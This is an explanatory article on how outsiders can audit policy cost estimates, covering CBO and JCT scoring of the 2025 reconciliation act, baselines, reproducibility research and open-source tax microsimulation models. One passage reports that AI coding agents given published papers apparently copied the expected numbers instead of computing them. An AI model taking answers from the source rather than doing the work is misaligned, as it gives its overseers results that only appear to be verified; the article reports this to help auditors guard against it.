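# Public auditing of policy analysis: from Congressional Budget Office estimates to AI-generated models

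## What can be checked in a policy analysis

A policy analysis is a reasoned estimate of what a law, rule or programme would cost and what effects it would have. Governments act on these estimates, and a public audit is a check of one by someone who did not write it and does not answer to its author. In the United States, the best-known source of such estimates is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which Congress created in 1974. It has about 270 staff and publishes roughly a thousand cost estimates a year, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026). Ministries, think tanks and lobby groups write many more, as increasingly do language models (AI systems that are trained on text and can write, reason and run code). Most citizens could not produce any of these estimates, but they could check parts of one with little more than patience and the text of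 the bill.

### The parts of an analysis

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would let parents claim $100 a month for each child under six and abolish an older grant for poor families that costs $24 million a year. An analyst in the state budget office has to estimate the cost. The state has 200,000 children under six, according to a household survey. The analyst expects parents to claim for 80 percent of them, which makes 160,000 children at $1,200 a year, or $192 million. Ending the old grant saves $24 million. Some parents will probably work slightly fewer hours once they receive the money, and the analyst estimates the lost income tax at $4 million. The net cost is $172 million a year. The analyst also estimates that the benefit would lift 9,000 children above the poverty line, and recommends that the legislature pass the bill.

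| Part | In the child benefit | An error an auditor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | A parent "may claim" $100 a month per child under six | The analyst treated the payment as automatic |
| Baseline (what happens without the bill) | The old grant goes on costing $24 million a year | The old grant was about to expire anyway, so ending it saves nothing |
| Data | A survey count of 200,000 children | The survey misses many newborns |
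| Behavioural assumptions | Parents claim for 80 percent of children; some work less | The 80 percent comes from a different kind of programme |
| Model | Children × claim rate × $1,200, minus the old grant, plus lost tax | The spreadsheet counts the lost tax twice |
| Result | $172 million a year | The summary prints a figure from an earlier draft |
| Stated uncertainty | $148 million if parents claim for 70 percent, $196 million if for 90 | The range varies the claim rate and nothing else |
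| Value judgement | Lifting 9,000 children out of poverty is worth the money | The analyst presents this as a finding |

Some inputs to a policy analysis are much easier for an outsider to trace than others. *A Framework for Open Policy Analysis* (Hoces de la Guardia, Grant and Miguel, 2021) sorts them into published research, data about the case at hand, and guesswork that fills the remaining gaps. Guesswork is the hardest to trace because it often exists only in an analyst's memory and is lost when the analyst leaves the job. The paper recommends labeling each number from research with its page and table, each dataset with a link, and each guess with the analyst's name and the date.

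The value judgement differs in kind from the other seven parts. Manski (2026), an economist who works on uncertainty in policy forecasts, separated three questions in a speech accepting a Frontiers Award: what counts as social welfare, which actions are feasible, and what anyone knows about their consequences. For the child benefit, $172 million divided by 9,000 children is about $19,000 a year for each child who leaves poverty. An auditor can check both numbers and the division, but no dataset can show whether the result is worth that much. CBO makes no recommendations because it holds that policy choices involve value judgements the agency should not make. Many other producers of analysis do recommend policies, so an auditor has to find where the estimate ends and the recommendation begins.

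### Four questions for an audit

An auditor can check whether the calculations can be reproduced, whether an independent method gives a similar result, whether the forecast came true, and whether the assumptions are reasonable. An analysis can pass some of these checks and fail others.

Reproduction means getting the same result again from the same data and code. For the child benefit, an auditor reruns the spreadsheet and gets $172 million, so the analysis passes. With real work, the files needed for this check are often missing. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018 and found data available for only 24 percent. The team tested 143 papers and reproduced 54 percent precisely and 74 percent at least approximately. The approximate rate was 91 percent where both data and code had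 been shared, and 38 percent where the team had to rebuild the dataset from public sources, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), examined 110 articles from leading journals that require data and code sharing, and reproduced more than 85 percent of the claims. These are research papers, which supply the inputs to policy analysis. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found no comparable record of failures for policy analyses themselves, though they saw similar incentives.

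Replication means testing a result with independently built data, code or methods. Suppose a university economist counts children from birth and school records instead of the survey and finds 230,000. At the same 80 percent claim rate, the net cost is about $201 million, so the original estimate looks $29 million too low even though its spreadsheet reproduced perfectly. But because the economist reused the 80 percent rate, matching counts would have supported only the number of children, not the share of parents who will claim.

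Even neutral experts often get different results when they analyse the same data with different methods. In a project that the Center for Open Science helped coordinate, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 papers. About 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only 34 percent gave the same result within a narrow tolerance. The 34 percent figure matters more for budget estimates, because a legislature needs to know how much a policy would change spending as well as whether it would raise or lower it.

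When estimates disagree, an auditor can often trace the gap to a few inputs. Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that a wealth tax in the United States would raise $187 billion a year, while Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers estimated $25 billion to $75 billion. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues changed two inputs in the lower estimate, computing death rates from age 60 instead of 70 and using an effective tax rate of 13 percent instead of 13.5 percent. These changes raised the top of the range from $75 billion to $167 billion. This does not show which inputs are right, but it narrows the disagreement mainly to which death rates to use.

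A retrospective review compares an earlier forecast with what happened. In the child benefit's first full year, the state paid $193 million, close to the forecast of $192 million. According to the claim records, parents of 230,000 children were eligible, and they claimed for 161,000, or 70 percent. The analyst had counted too few eligible children and overestimated the share whose parents would claim, and the two errors cancelled out. If a publicity campaign later raises that share to 80 percent, payments will rise to about $221 million, and the original forecast will not help explain the increase.

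The analysis fails the remaining check, which is on its assumptions. The analyst took the 80 percent figure from a programme that paid families automatically when they registered a birth. Under this bill, a parent "may claim", so parents would have to submit a form by a deadline, and some would never hear that they could. A careful reader with no training in economics could have raised that objection before the vote.

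*Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) explains that correct arithmetic settles so little because conclusions depend on assumptions as well as data. With the data fixed, an analyst can reach a stronger conclusion only by making stronger assumptions, which are less credible. In 2010, CBO estimated that the health care legislation then before Congress would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the agency, calculated that it would raise them by $562 billion. The estimates differ by $700 billion because Holtz-Eakin rejected CBO's assumptions and substituted his own; he did not accuse the agency of an arithmetic error.

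A similar dispute arose over cocaine policy in the 1990s. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, estimated that cutting American cocaine consumption by 1 percent would require an extra $34 million for treatment or $783 million for control in the source countries. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that intercepting cocaine near its source would cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Supporters of treatment and of interdiction each quoted their preferred study to Congress. A National Research Council committee chaired by Manski examined both studies and advised against basing policy on either. The interdiction study, for instance, relied on the assumption that only interdiction caused cocaine prices to depart from a smooth decline.

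Reasonable people will differ about assumptions, so this check rarely ends in a clear pass or fail. An auditor can still find out which assumptions matter. In the child benefit estimate, changing the claim rate by ten percentage points changes the cost by $24 million, while doubling the effect on working hours changes it by $4 million, so an auditor's limited time is better spent on the claim rate.

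Evidence from research papers suggests that no single check can stand in for the rest. Abatayo and 85 co-authors, whose results the Center for Open Science summarises, found that different measures of repeatability and credibility are only weakly related.

### The world without the law

The state's accounts record what it paid out under the child benefit, but not the $4 million of lost income tax. That figure compares what parents earned with what they would have earned had the bill failed. Nobody can observe the second amount, called the counterfactual, once a government adopts the policy for everyone.

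Yₜ(u) is the number of hours that parent u works with the benefit, and Y꜀(u) is the number the same parent would work over the same period without it. The effect of the benefit on that parent is Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u). No one can observe both terms, because the parent either receives the benefit in that period or doesn't. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

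Holland describes two ways to address the problem. One is to assume that something stays constant, for example that parents would have kept working the hours they worked last year. That assumption would fail in a recession. The other is to estimate an average effect, E(Yₜ) − E(Y꜀), instead of the effect on a single parent, using some people who get the benefit and others who do not. *Test and Learn*, an annex to British government guidance, takes the second approach and uses a group or period that the policy did not affect as a proxy for the world without it. Parents in a neighbouring state could serve as that group if the two states' economies move together. Both approaches rely on assumptions that no one can fully test.

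The choice of assumption can reverse the finding. Manski and Daniel Nagin studied whether young offenders in Utah reoffend more after confinement in a residential facility than after treatment outside one. The records suggest that confining everyone would increase reoffending under the assumption that judges choose the sentence that minimises it, but would reduce reoffending under the assumption that judges simply confine the offenders they consider high-risk.

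Most of the bills CBO analyses never become law, and the estimates for those that do are often hard to check. *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* (Elmendorf, 2013), written when Elmendorf directed the agency, explains that a law's effect may be a small part of a large account and that Congress sometimes amends a bill after CBO has estimated its cost. Medicare's prescription drug programme was a rare exception, because it was new and its payments could be separately compared with the forecast. A government can make later checks easier by planning for them. The *Magenta Book* (2026), Britain's central guidance on evaluating policy, tells officials to consider before launch whether they can pilot a measure or arrange its roll-out so as to learn more from it. If the state drew lots to decide which counties started the child benefit first, auditors could compare them with the other counties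 for a year.

### Who checks, and with what

| Auditor | Time | Skill | Data access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | Hours, unless someone pays them to sit on a panel | Can read a bill, notice who is missing and weigh values; rarely can run a model | Published documents | They live under the law, but one person's check seldom changes it |
| Independent experts | Weeks to years | Methods and knowledge of the subject | Public data; restricted files if an agency agrees | Careers reward new findings more than confirmations |
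| Rival analysts | Days, if a vote is near | Often equal to the author's | Their own models and data | They look hardest for errors that hurt the other side |
| Courts | Months to years, once someone sues | Strong on reasoning and procedure, weaker on modelling | Mainly the record before them | A duty to rule, on the points the parties raise |
| Other software | Minutes to hours | Runs and repairs code, compares text with sources | The files an operator supplies | No career at stake, but instructions can skew the output |

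Official analysts have better access to data than outside auditors do. The law entitles CBO to obtain information from federal agencies, a right that professors and newspapers don't have. Some records, such as individual tax returns and medical files, should stay private even if releasing them would help auditors. Analysts may also have their own reasons to withhold material. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues point out that analysts working to tight deadlines make mistakes they would rather not expose, and that contractors may hide their methods from competitors.

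Labour is also scarce. *PaperRepro* (2026), which proposes an automated system for reproducing social science papers, cites an effort that took 347 researchers to reproduce 110 of them. Software is already good at the mechanical part of this work. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and run code. Given the data and code behind 54 papers, Claude Code completed 93.4 percent of 221 tasks correctly and Codex 62.1 percent. The researchers chose tasks with known answers, so the scores measure the agents' performance, not the soundness of the papers.

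Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents correctly identified all ten. When Alizadeh and colleagues added the published papers to the files, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3 percent and Codex's to 90 percent, apparently because the agents took the expected numbers from the papers. Ten tasks is a small sample, but auditors can easily guard against this problem by running the software before showing it the official answer. It is harder to determine whether any of these auditors could check an AI analyst more capable than themselves.

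### Knowledge and the right to decide

The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing best does not entitle someone to rule, which would apply even to people who forecast the effects of laws much better than others. He calls the opposite inference the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which they are. He denies that this knowledge gives them authority, by which he means the moral power to require things of others by command: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Few people have consented to their government, so its authority needs another basis, and Estlund looks for one acceptable to every reasonable point of view. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Circularity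 of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a better answer than "because there are more of us". But Estlund does not base his case on the majority's size. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because the procedure tends to get things right.

That tendency is why public checking matters to democracy. Voters and legislators who cannot test a forecast have to accept or reject it on its author's reputation, and opposing sides may not agree on what that reputation is. Fabienne Peter argues in *Political Authority and Expertise* that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise is not available, so there may also be less expertise to defer to than the confident numbers imply. An audit tests the knowledge behind a decision but doesn't change who has the right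 to make it. If an auditor shows legislators that the 80 percent claim rate they were about to rely on is unfounded, they may still vote for the child benefit. The finding gives neither the auditor nor the budget office any special say in whether $19,000 a child is too much.

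## Following a congressional cost estimate from bill to number

The forecast members of Congress see most often is a score, an official estimate of how a bill would change federal spending, revenue and deficits relative to the baseline. The law requires CBO to produce one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. Scores are advisory, but the budget committees can use them to decide whether a bill breaks the chamber's spending rules. An outsider can follow much of the path from a bill's text to its score.

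### Who estimates what

CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) share the work of estimating a bill's cost. JCT is a congressional committee created in 1926, with a nonpartisan staff. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires CBO to use JCT's figures for any change to the tax code, according to CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JCT therefore estimates changes to income, payroll, estate and most excise taxes, while CBO estimates spending and the remaining revenue, such as customs duties and fines. For the climate provisions that Congress passed in 2022, JCT estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the grants.

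JCT builds its estimates on CBO's projections of the economy and of tax revenue, so an error in those projections can affect both the tax and spending estimates in a score. When a tax change and a spending change interact, the two staffs estimate the combined effect together.

### From legal text to ten-year table

President Trump signed Public Law 119-21, which its supporters called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on July 4, 2025. CBO calls it the 2025 reconciliation act because Congress passed it under reconciliation, a fast-track procedure for budget bills. Section 71301 ends tax credits for health insurance premiums for several groups of immigrants, starting in 2027. CBO estimated that this would cut spending by $69.8 billion over ten years. Representative Andrew Clyde later asked how many people the section would affect, and CBO explained most of the steps behind its estimate in its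 reply, published in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026).

Analysts start with the bill as written, ignoring what its sponsors intended and how Congress might later amend it. Where a law leaves decisions to a government department, they have to predict those decisions. For section 71301, they listed who would lose the credit based on immigration status, including people with pending asylum claims, temporary workers and refugees.

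The next step is to estimate the baseline, which here is the number of people who would have received the credit without the law. CBO started from its January 2025 population projections and adjusted them for court rulings and government actions up to April 10, 2025. It kept that cutoff for every version of the bill so that the estimates stayed comparable. When an administration has proposed a rule but not completed it, CBO typically counts half of the rule's expected budget effect.

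CBO used records from the immigration service and the State Department to count the people in each group. It then estimated how many had incomes that qualified them for the credit, and how many of those would sign up for insurance. For this last, behavioural step, CBO assumed that recent immigrants use federal programmes less than similar people born in the United States. It cited three studies, one of them a survey of low-income adults in Texas, so an auditor could ask how well Texas represents the country.

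CBO estimated that an average of 800,000 fewer people a year would have subsidised coverage from the insurance marketplaces, and 200,000 fewer would have coverage from a related programme for people on low incomes. Over ten years, that is about 10 million fewer years of coverage. Dividing the $69.8 billion saving by 10 million gives roughly $7,000 per person per year, which an auditor can compare with the average subsidy. CBO did not break the total down by immigration status, so nobody outside the agency can check how much of the saving comes from a particular group, such as refugees.

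Hundreds of such estimates go into a table with a column for each fiscal year. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) groups them by the committee responsible and shows spending, revenue and the net effect on the deficit, in millions of dollars. JCT publishes a separate table for tax provisions. One line in its *Estimated Revenue Effects of Tax Provisions Contained in a Senate Substitute* puts the cost of transfers from college savings plans to accounts for disabled people at $11 million over ten years. The code "tyba 12/31/25" beside it means the change applies to tax years beginning after that date.

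Many CBO estimates also have a "Basis of Estimate" section on sources and methods, and the especially uncertain ones discuss what could make them wrong. CBO's estimates usually give a single number, meant to fall in the middle of the likely outcomes, rather than a range. CBO says that calculating a range would substantially delay the estimate, and that data on the likelihood of different outcomes are scarcer than data on averages.

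Senior staff review an estimate before CBO sends it to the bill's sponsor and the relevant committees and posts it online at about the same time. CBO also asks outside experts to comment on drafts of many of its longer reports, though when schedules are tight it may ask them about the previous edition instead. In the first three months of 2026, the agency published 263 cost estimates and ended the quarter with 282 more in preparation (CBO, 2026).

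### One law, several totals

Newspapers and politicians have quoted at least three different ten-year costs for the 2025 act, all from CBO and all correct. The bill the House passed in May 2025 had three more.

| What the estimate counts (2025–2034, relative to CBO's January 2025 baseline) | House-passed bill | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate, without interest | $2.4 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
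| The same, plus interest on the added debt | $3.0 trillion | $4.1 trillion |
| Dynamic estimate, including interest | $3.4 trillion | $4.2 trillion |

A conventional estimate allows for many changes in behaviour but holds the size of the economy fixed. CBO (2025) estimated that the enacted law would increase deficits by $3.4 trillion. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tax Law to Add $3.4 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025) reports that revenue would fall by $4.5 trillion and spending by $1.1 trillion.

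The government will have to borrow that $3.4 trillion and pay interest on it. Cost estimates leave this interest out by long-standing convention, and CBO would change the practice for budget enforcement only if the budget committees told it to. Members of Congress can request the figure separately. CBO estimated the interest at $718 billion, for a total of $4.1 trillion.

A dynamic estimate also counts the budget effects of changes in the size of the economy. CBO expects the law to increase growth, which reduces deficits by $280 billion through extra tax receipts. But it also expects the law to push up interest rates, which adds $405 billion to deficits, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Together, these effects increase deficits by $125 billion. Dynamic estimates raised the cost of both the House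 bill and the final law, although supporters of tax cuts often expect such estimates to lower it.

A working paper by CBO (2026) explains how the agency estimated the economic effects. For 2025 and 2026 it relied on a short-term model. A policy directly changes demand for goods and services by some amount, ΔD, and that change spreads through the economy to produce a total change in output, ΔY:

ΔY = ΔD × demand multiplier

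If a policy directly adds $100 billion to demand, CBO's central multiplier of 1.15 implies $115 billion of extra output over the following four quarters. Its low and high multipliers imply $38 billion and $190 billion. Output then drops below the level it would otherwise have reached, partly because CBO expects the Federal Reserve to respond to higher inflation. After eight quarters, the cumulative gain falls to $50 billion.

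The size of ΔD depends on who gets the money. CBO assumes that households unable to borrow or save spend all of an extra dollar in the year they receive it. Other households spend two cents for each dollar added to the present value of their lifetime income. A reader who doubts the early boost to growth can therefore check how many households CBO puts in each group. From 2027, CBO gives increasing weight to a second model, in which growth depends mainly on how much people work and how much businesses invest.

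Dynamic estimates take longer to produce, which makes them less useful to legislators. A House rule requires one, where practicable, for major bills, including any whose gross budget effect reaches 0.25 percent of gross domestic product in a single year. The House passed its version of the 2025 act on May 22, but CBO didn't publish the dynamic estimate until June 17. CBO published its dynamic estimate of the final law in February 2026, seven months after the president signed the bill.

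### Current law or current policy

The largest dispute over the act's cost was about the baseline used to measure it, not about growth or interest. Many tax cuts from 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and the act extended them. CBO's baseline followed the law and assumed they would expire. Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, substituted a baseline that assumed they would continue.

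As a simplified example, suppose the government would collect $500 billion a year if a tax cut expired and $460 billion if it continued. A bill extending the cut would cost $40 billion a year measured against current law and nothing against current policy, though the government would collect $460 billion whichever baseline was used.

CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) reports that the tax-writing committee's part of the Senate bill would increase deficits by nearly $3.5 trillion over ten years relative to CBO's baseline, but reduce them by $0.3 trillion relative to Graham's. The whole Senate bill would increase deficits by nearly $3.3 trillion relative to CBO's baseline or reduce them by $507.6 billion relative to Graham's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025).

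Both pairs of numbers are about $3.8 trillion apart, for a simple reason:

score = deficits with the bill − deficits in the baseline

The first term stays the same when the baseline changes. The $3.8 trillion is the difference between two projections of a world without the bill, so it does not measure what the bill does. But the choice of baseline did affect how the Senate could pass the bill, because senators can object to reconciliation provisions that increase deficits after the period the budget covers. CBO found that the tax title would increase those deficits relative to its own baseline but not relative to Graham's.

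Townhall's *OMB Director Projects Budget Bill Will Cut Deficit by $1.4T* reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called CBO's baseline "artificial" because it assumes that spending continues forever while tax cuts end. He has a point that the baseline treats the two unequally. A 1985 law requires CBO to assume that most large spending programmes continue after they expire, which added $1.8 trillion to projected spending for 2026–2035 in the January 2025 baseline. Food assistance accounted for $1.1 trillion of that. CBO must also assume that Social Security and highway programmes will pay in full after their trust funds run out, which added another $1.7 trillion. The law also requires CBO to assume that some expiring excise taxes continue, worth $0.4 trillion, but it has no such requirement for expiring income tax cuts.

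When Congress first passes a temporary tax cut, the score includes its cost only up to the expiry date. If a later score treats the extension as costing nothing, the cost of the additional years never appears in any score. CBO usually addresses the same problem in food assistance by publishing the cost of an extension relative to current law as well as to the baseline, which is a good rule for tax cuts too.

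An auditor can also avoid the dispute by looking at the level of debt instead of the change from a baseline. CBO projected that federal debt would reach 127 percent of GDP in 2034 under the enacted law, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. That projection is the same whichever baseline Congress uses for the score.

### What an outsider can obtain

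CBO has recently published much more of its code. By April 2026 it had 25 repositories, or collections of code and documentation, on the software-sharing site GitHub, according to *Transparency at CBO* (2026). They include ten models that CBO released that February. One projects revenue from tariffs, and another projects the balances of the Social Security trust funds. Others cover narrower subjects such as Navy ship maintenance, Medicare payments to doctors and oil sales from the strategic reserve.

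Some of the code lets users reproduce published figures, including CBO's projections of private health insurance premiums. The agency also publishes spending projections for individual budget accounts, detailed economic forecasts and a calculator for interest costs. The Yale Budget Lab used CBO's code for taxes on investment in building an open-source tax model. In June 2026 CBO added a working paper on how the 2025 act affects the amount people work, and it planned to release more code during the year.

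These materials still do not allow anyone to rebuild the score of the 2025 act. Four things are missing:

- The links between the parts. An outsider can run the tariff model but cannot trace how its output combines with other models to produce a final total.
- JCT's code. The committee publishes its revenue tables but not the models behind them.
- Confidential records, including individual tax returns, medical files and data that companies supply under agreements restricting their use.
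- Work on unpublished proposals. CBO gives committees confidential estimates while they are drafting, so the public cannot see which options a committee rejected or what they would have cost.

*A Good Start*, from the newsletter libertylensecon, praised CBO for the new releases but called JCT "a black box". JCT's lack of disclosure matters especially for the 2025 act, because JCT estimated the tax provisions that account for most of the $4.5 trillion revenue loss.

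### The CBO Show Your Work Act

Representative Warren Davidson and 32 other House Republicans introduced the *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025) in January 2025. It would require CBO to publish every model it uses to estimate the effects of legislation. For each estimate, CBO would also have to publish the data, code and assumptions outsiders need to replicate it. Where the law forbids releasing data, CBO would instead list the variables, provide averages and correlations where allowed, cite the law and name someone with access to the data.

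Supporters argue that a number with such influence over legislation should be open to the same checks as academic research. Replication would also let a legislator change a disputed assumption and see how much the total changes, rather than accept or reject the whole estimate. The newsletter recommends that Congress pass the bill and extend it to JCT. Without that extension, outsiders could replicate CBO's spending estimates for a law like the 2025 act but would have to accept the larger tax estimates on trust.

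CBO says it supports replication but cannot always make it possible. Publishing some models would reveal confidential data even if the agency withheld the data, because users could work backwards from published projections to the inputs. The bill does not address this problem, because it makes an exception for restricted data but none for models.

CBO's other objections concern time and staff. Analysts who prepare code for public use have less time for estimates that Congress needs before a vote, and the agency already receives more requests than it can handle. The bill provides no money for the extra work. But it sets no deadline for publishing the files behind each estimate, so CBO could release a score in time for a vote and the supporting code later. Dedicated funding would help, and so might the AI tools that CBO staff already use to write code and documentation. Confidentiality is a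 harder problem. CBO suggests that Congress could give independent researchers access to the same restricted data, including tax records.

The bill went to the House Budget Committee on the day it was introduced and had not advanced by June 2026, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025). Members have introduced versions regularly since 2017. The current one will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

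### How to read a cost estimate

A reader with an hour and no special software can make these checks:

1. Match the estimate to the exact version of the bill. The 2025 act had different scores for the House, Senate and final texts.
2. Find the baseline, usually in the title or the notes, and ask whether another official estimate uses a different one.
3. Write down the years covered and the units. Most tables are in millions of dollars.
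4. Check whether the total includes interest and changes in the size of the economy.
5. Find the few lines that account for most of the total, and note whether CBO or JCT estimated them.
6. For a line that affects people directly, divide the dollars by the number of people and ask whether the answer is plausible.
7. Look for provisions that expire within the ten years. Making ten temporary parts of the 2025 act permanent would add $858 billion, including interest, and raise its cost to about $5 trillion.

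People often misquote CBO figures by leaving out the bill, method, period or baseline behind them. "CBO says $3.4 trillion" could refer to the conventional estimate of the enacted law or the dynamic estimate of the House bill. The $4.7 trillion in the February 2026 budget outlook by CBO (2026) covers 2026–2035, so the gap between it and the earlier $4.2 trillion does not mean that the law became $500 billion more expensive. A claim that CBO found the Senate bill would reduce deficits is accurate only if it mentions the current-policy baseline. Conventional estimates include changes in behaviour but hold the size of the economy fixed, so it is wrong to say that they ignore behaviour.

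A number can also mislead when people repeat it without its explanation. House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) listed half a trillion dollars in Medicare cuts among the act's effects and correctly attributed them to automatic spending cuts. Repeating only the dollar figure implies that the act's own provisions make the cuts. They would instead come from a 2010 law that triggers automatic cuts when new legislation increases deficits. CBO estimated them at $491 billion for 2027–2034. Congress can cancel such cuts, and in past years it has acted to reduce or avoid them.

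## Rebuilding an official estimate with open-source models

Outsiders cannot rerun a full score from JCT and CBO, but they can estimate the same reform with a different model and compare the results. Several groups publish tax and benefit models that anyone can download, and in 2026 Congress's research staff tested two of them against JCT's figures.

### How microsimulation works

These models use microsimulation, which applies tax or benefit rules to a sample of households under current and changed law, then adds up the differences. JCT, CBO and the Treasury have models with the same basic structure, according to the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a think tank that runs its own.

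Rebuilding an estimate starts with sample records. Most American modellers use the public use file, an anonymised sample of tax returns from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The latest one contains 207,696 records from 2015, according to the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington. The Tax Foundation (2026), another research group, still uses the 2011 file. Each record has a weight, the number of returns it represents. Americans filed about 150 million returns for 2015, so the average weight is roughly 700.

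Tax returns from 2015 do not describe taxpayers in 2026, so the modeller has to age the file. ITEP, for example, adjusts each type of income and each record's weight to match totals published by the IRS, CBO and others. The modeller also has to impute, or fill in, missing information. The IRS leaves out some details to protect privacy, and tax returns never include others, such as what a family that owes no tax spends on childcare. Modellers often take these values from similar households in a survey.

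A tax calculator, which is a program that encodes the tax law, then works out the tax on every record twice, once under current law and once under the reform. For each household h, the modeller multiplies the change in tax by the household's weight w, and adds up the results:

Change in revenue = Σ wₕ × (tax under reformₕ − tax under current lawₕ)

Suppose a country taxes the first $50,000 of income at 10 percent and the rest at 30 percent. A reform would raise the upper rate to 32 percent and give every household a $200 credit. The sample has three households.

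| Household | Income | Weight | Tax now | Tax under reform | Change | Weight × change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 1,500 | $3,000 | $2,800 | −$200 | −$300,000 |
| B | $80,000 | 1,000 | $14,000 | $14,400 | +$400 | +$400,000 |
| C | $300,000 | 100 | $80,000 | $84,800 | +$4,800 | +$480,000 |
| Total | | 2,600 | | | | +$580,000 |

This estimate is static because it assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. To account for changes in behaviour, the modeller needs an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. Under the reform, C keeps 68 cents of each extra dollar instead of 70, which is 2.9 percent less. With an elasticity of 0.35, C's income falls by 1 percent, or $3,000, and its tax falls by $960. If only C responds, the reform raises $484,000, which is $96,000 less than the static estimate.

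Getting C's weight wrong by a fifth would also change the total by $96,000. An auditor should therefore check how many rich households the file represents, and how the modeller arrived at that number, as carefully as the assumptions about behaviour that people usually argue over.

### Two open models against the official one

The Congressional Research Service's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026) tests Tax-Simulator, from the Budget Lab at Yale, and Tax-Calculator, from the Policy Simulation Library (PSL), a collection of open-source models. The service, which does research for members of Congress, has begun using both models to give members early, unofficial estimates while they draft tax bills. It ran each model with default settings and published the version numbers so others can repeat the test.

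The first test covered six tax expenditures, which are special provisions, such as credits and deductions, that reduce tax revenue. One of the six, the net investment income tax, instead raises revenue by adding a 3.8 percent tax on the investment income of people with high incomes.

| Provision (2026, $ billions) | JCT | Yale | PSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rates on capital gains and dividends | 252.3 | 291.2 (+15%) | 290.0 (+15%) |
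| Child tax credit | 128.4 | 135.9 (+6%) | 142.5 (+11%) |
| Earned income tax credit | 67.2 | 71.6 (+7%) | 73.6 (+10%) |
| Pass-through business deduction | 76.4 | 70.1 (−8%) | 62.0 (−19%) |
| State and local tax deduction | 59.5 | 60.0 (+1%) | 55.5 (−7%) |
| Net investment income tax (revenue raised) | 61.4 | 57.3 (−7%) | 75.7 (+23%) |

On capital gains, the two open models are within half a percent of each other and 15 percent above JCT, though the gap with JCT shrinks to 3 or 4 percent by 2029. Both models start from the 2015 public use file, so they can share its errors, and an auditor who ran only those two might mistake their agreement for confirmation. JCT has more recent confidential returns.

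JCT's figures are also estimates and may be wrong. The Treasury put the 2026 cost of the lower rates on capital gains and dividends at $171.8 billion, 32 percent below JCT's figure, and the cost of the child tax credit at $91.1 billion, 29 percent below. Different definitions may explain some of this, but on both provisions the two official estimates are further apart than either open model's estimate is from JCT's.

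For the second test, the Congressional Research Service ran eleven invented reforms through both models. JCT has not estimated these reforms, so the test shows only how closely the models' results match.

| Reform (change in revenue over 2026–2035, $ billions) | Yale | PSL | PSL ÷ Yale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top income tax rate from 37% to 39.6% | +459 | +465 | 1.01 |
| Cut all ordinary rates by 2 percentage points | −2,894 | −2,927 | 1.01 |
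| Tax capital gains and dividends as ordinary income | +2,827 | +2,772 | 0.98 |
| Cap the state and local tax deduction at $10,000 | +155 | +164 | 1.05 |
| Remove the income cap on Social Security tax | +2,402 | +2,862 | 1.19 |
| Raise the investment tax's income thresholds | −65 | −79 | 1.23 |
| Double the state and local deduction cap for couples and make the higher cap permanent | −528 | −651 | 1.23 |
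| Extend the investment tax to active business owners | +322 | +501 | 1.56 |
| Cut the top capital gains rate from 20% to 18% | −220 | −122 | 0.56 |
| Make the childcare credit refundable | −20 | −7 | 0.38 |
| Raise the pass-through deduction from 20% to 25% | −199 | −67 | 0.34 |

The models' estimates are closest for changes to ordinary tax rates. Revenue from these changes depends mainly on wages and other income that people report on their returns, so the modeller has little to guess. The close match is still partly luck. For the 39.6 percent rate, PSL's figure is higher than Yale's in 2027 ($41.6 billion against $39.2 billion) and lower in 2035 ($54.9 billion against $57.3 billion), and the differences mostly cancel over ten years. In 2026 PSL's figure is $41.1 billion and Yale's is $29.8 billion, probably mainly because the Yale model reports fiscal years, and fiscal 2026 ended in September,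 nine months after the reform began.

### Why the models disagree

The pass-through deduction lets owners of certain businesses deduct up to 20 percent of the profits they report on their personal tax returns. Its value depends on facts about each business that are missing from the 2015 file, so both teams had to impute them. The Congressional Research Service advises treating both estimates with caution.

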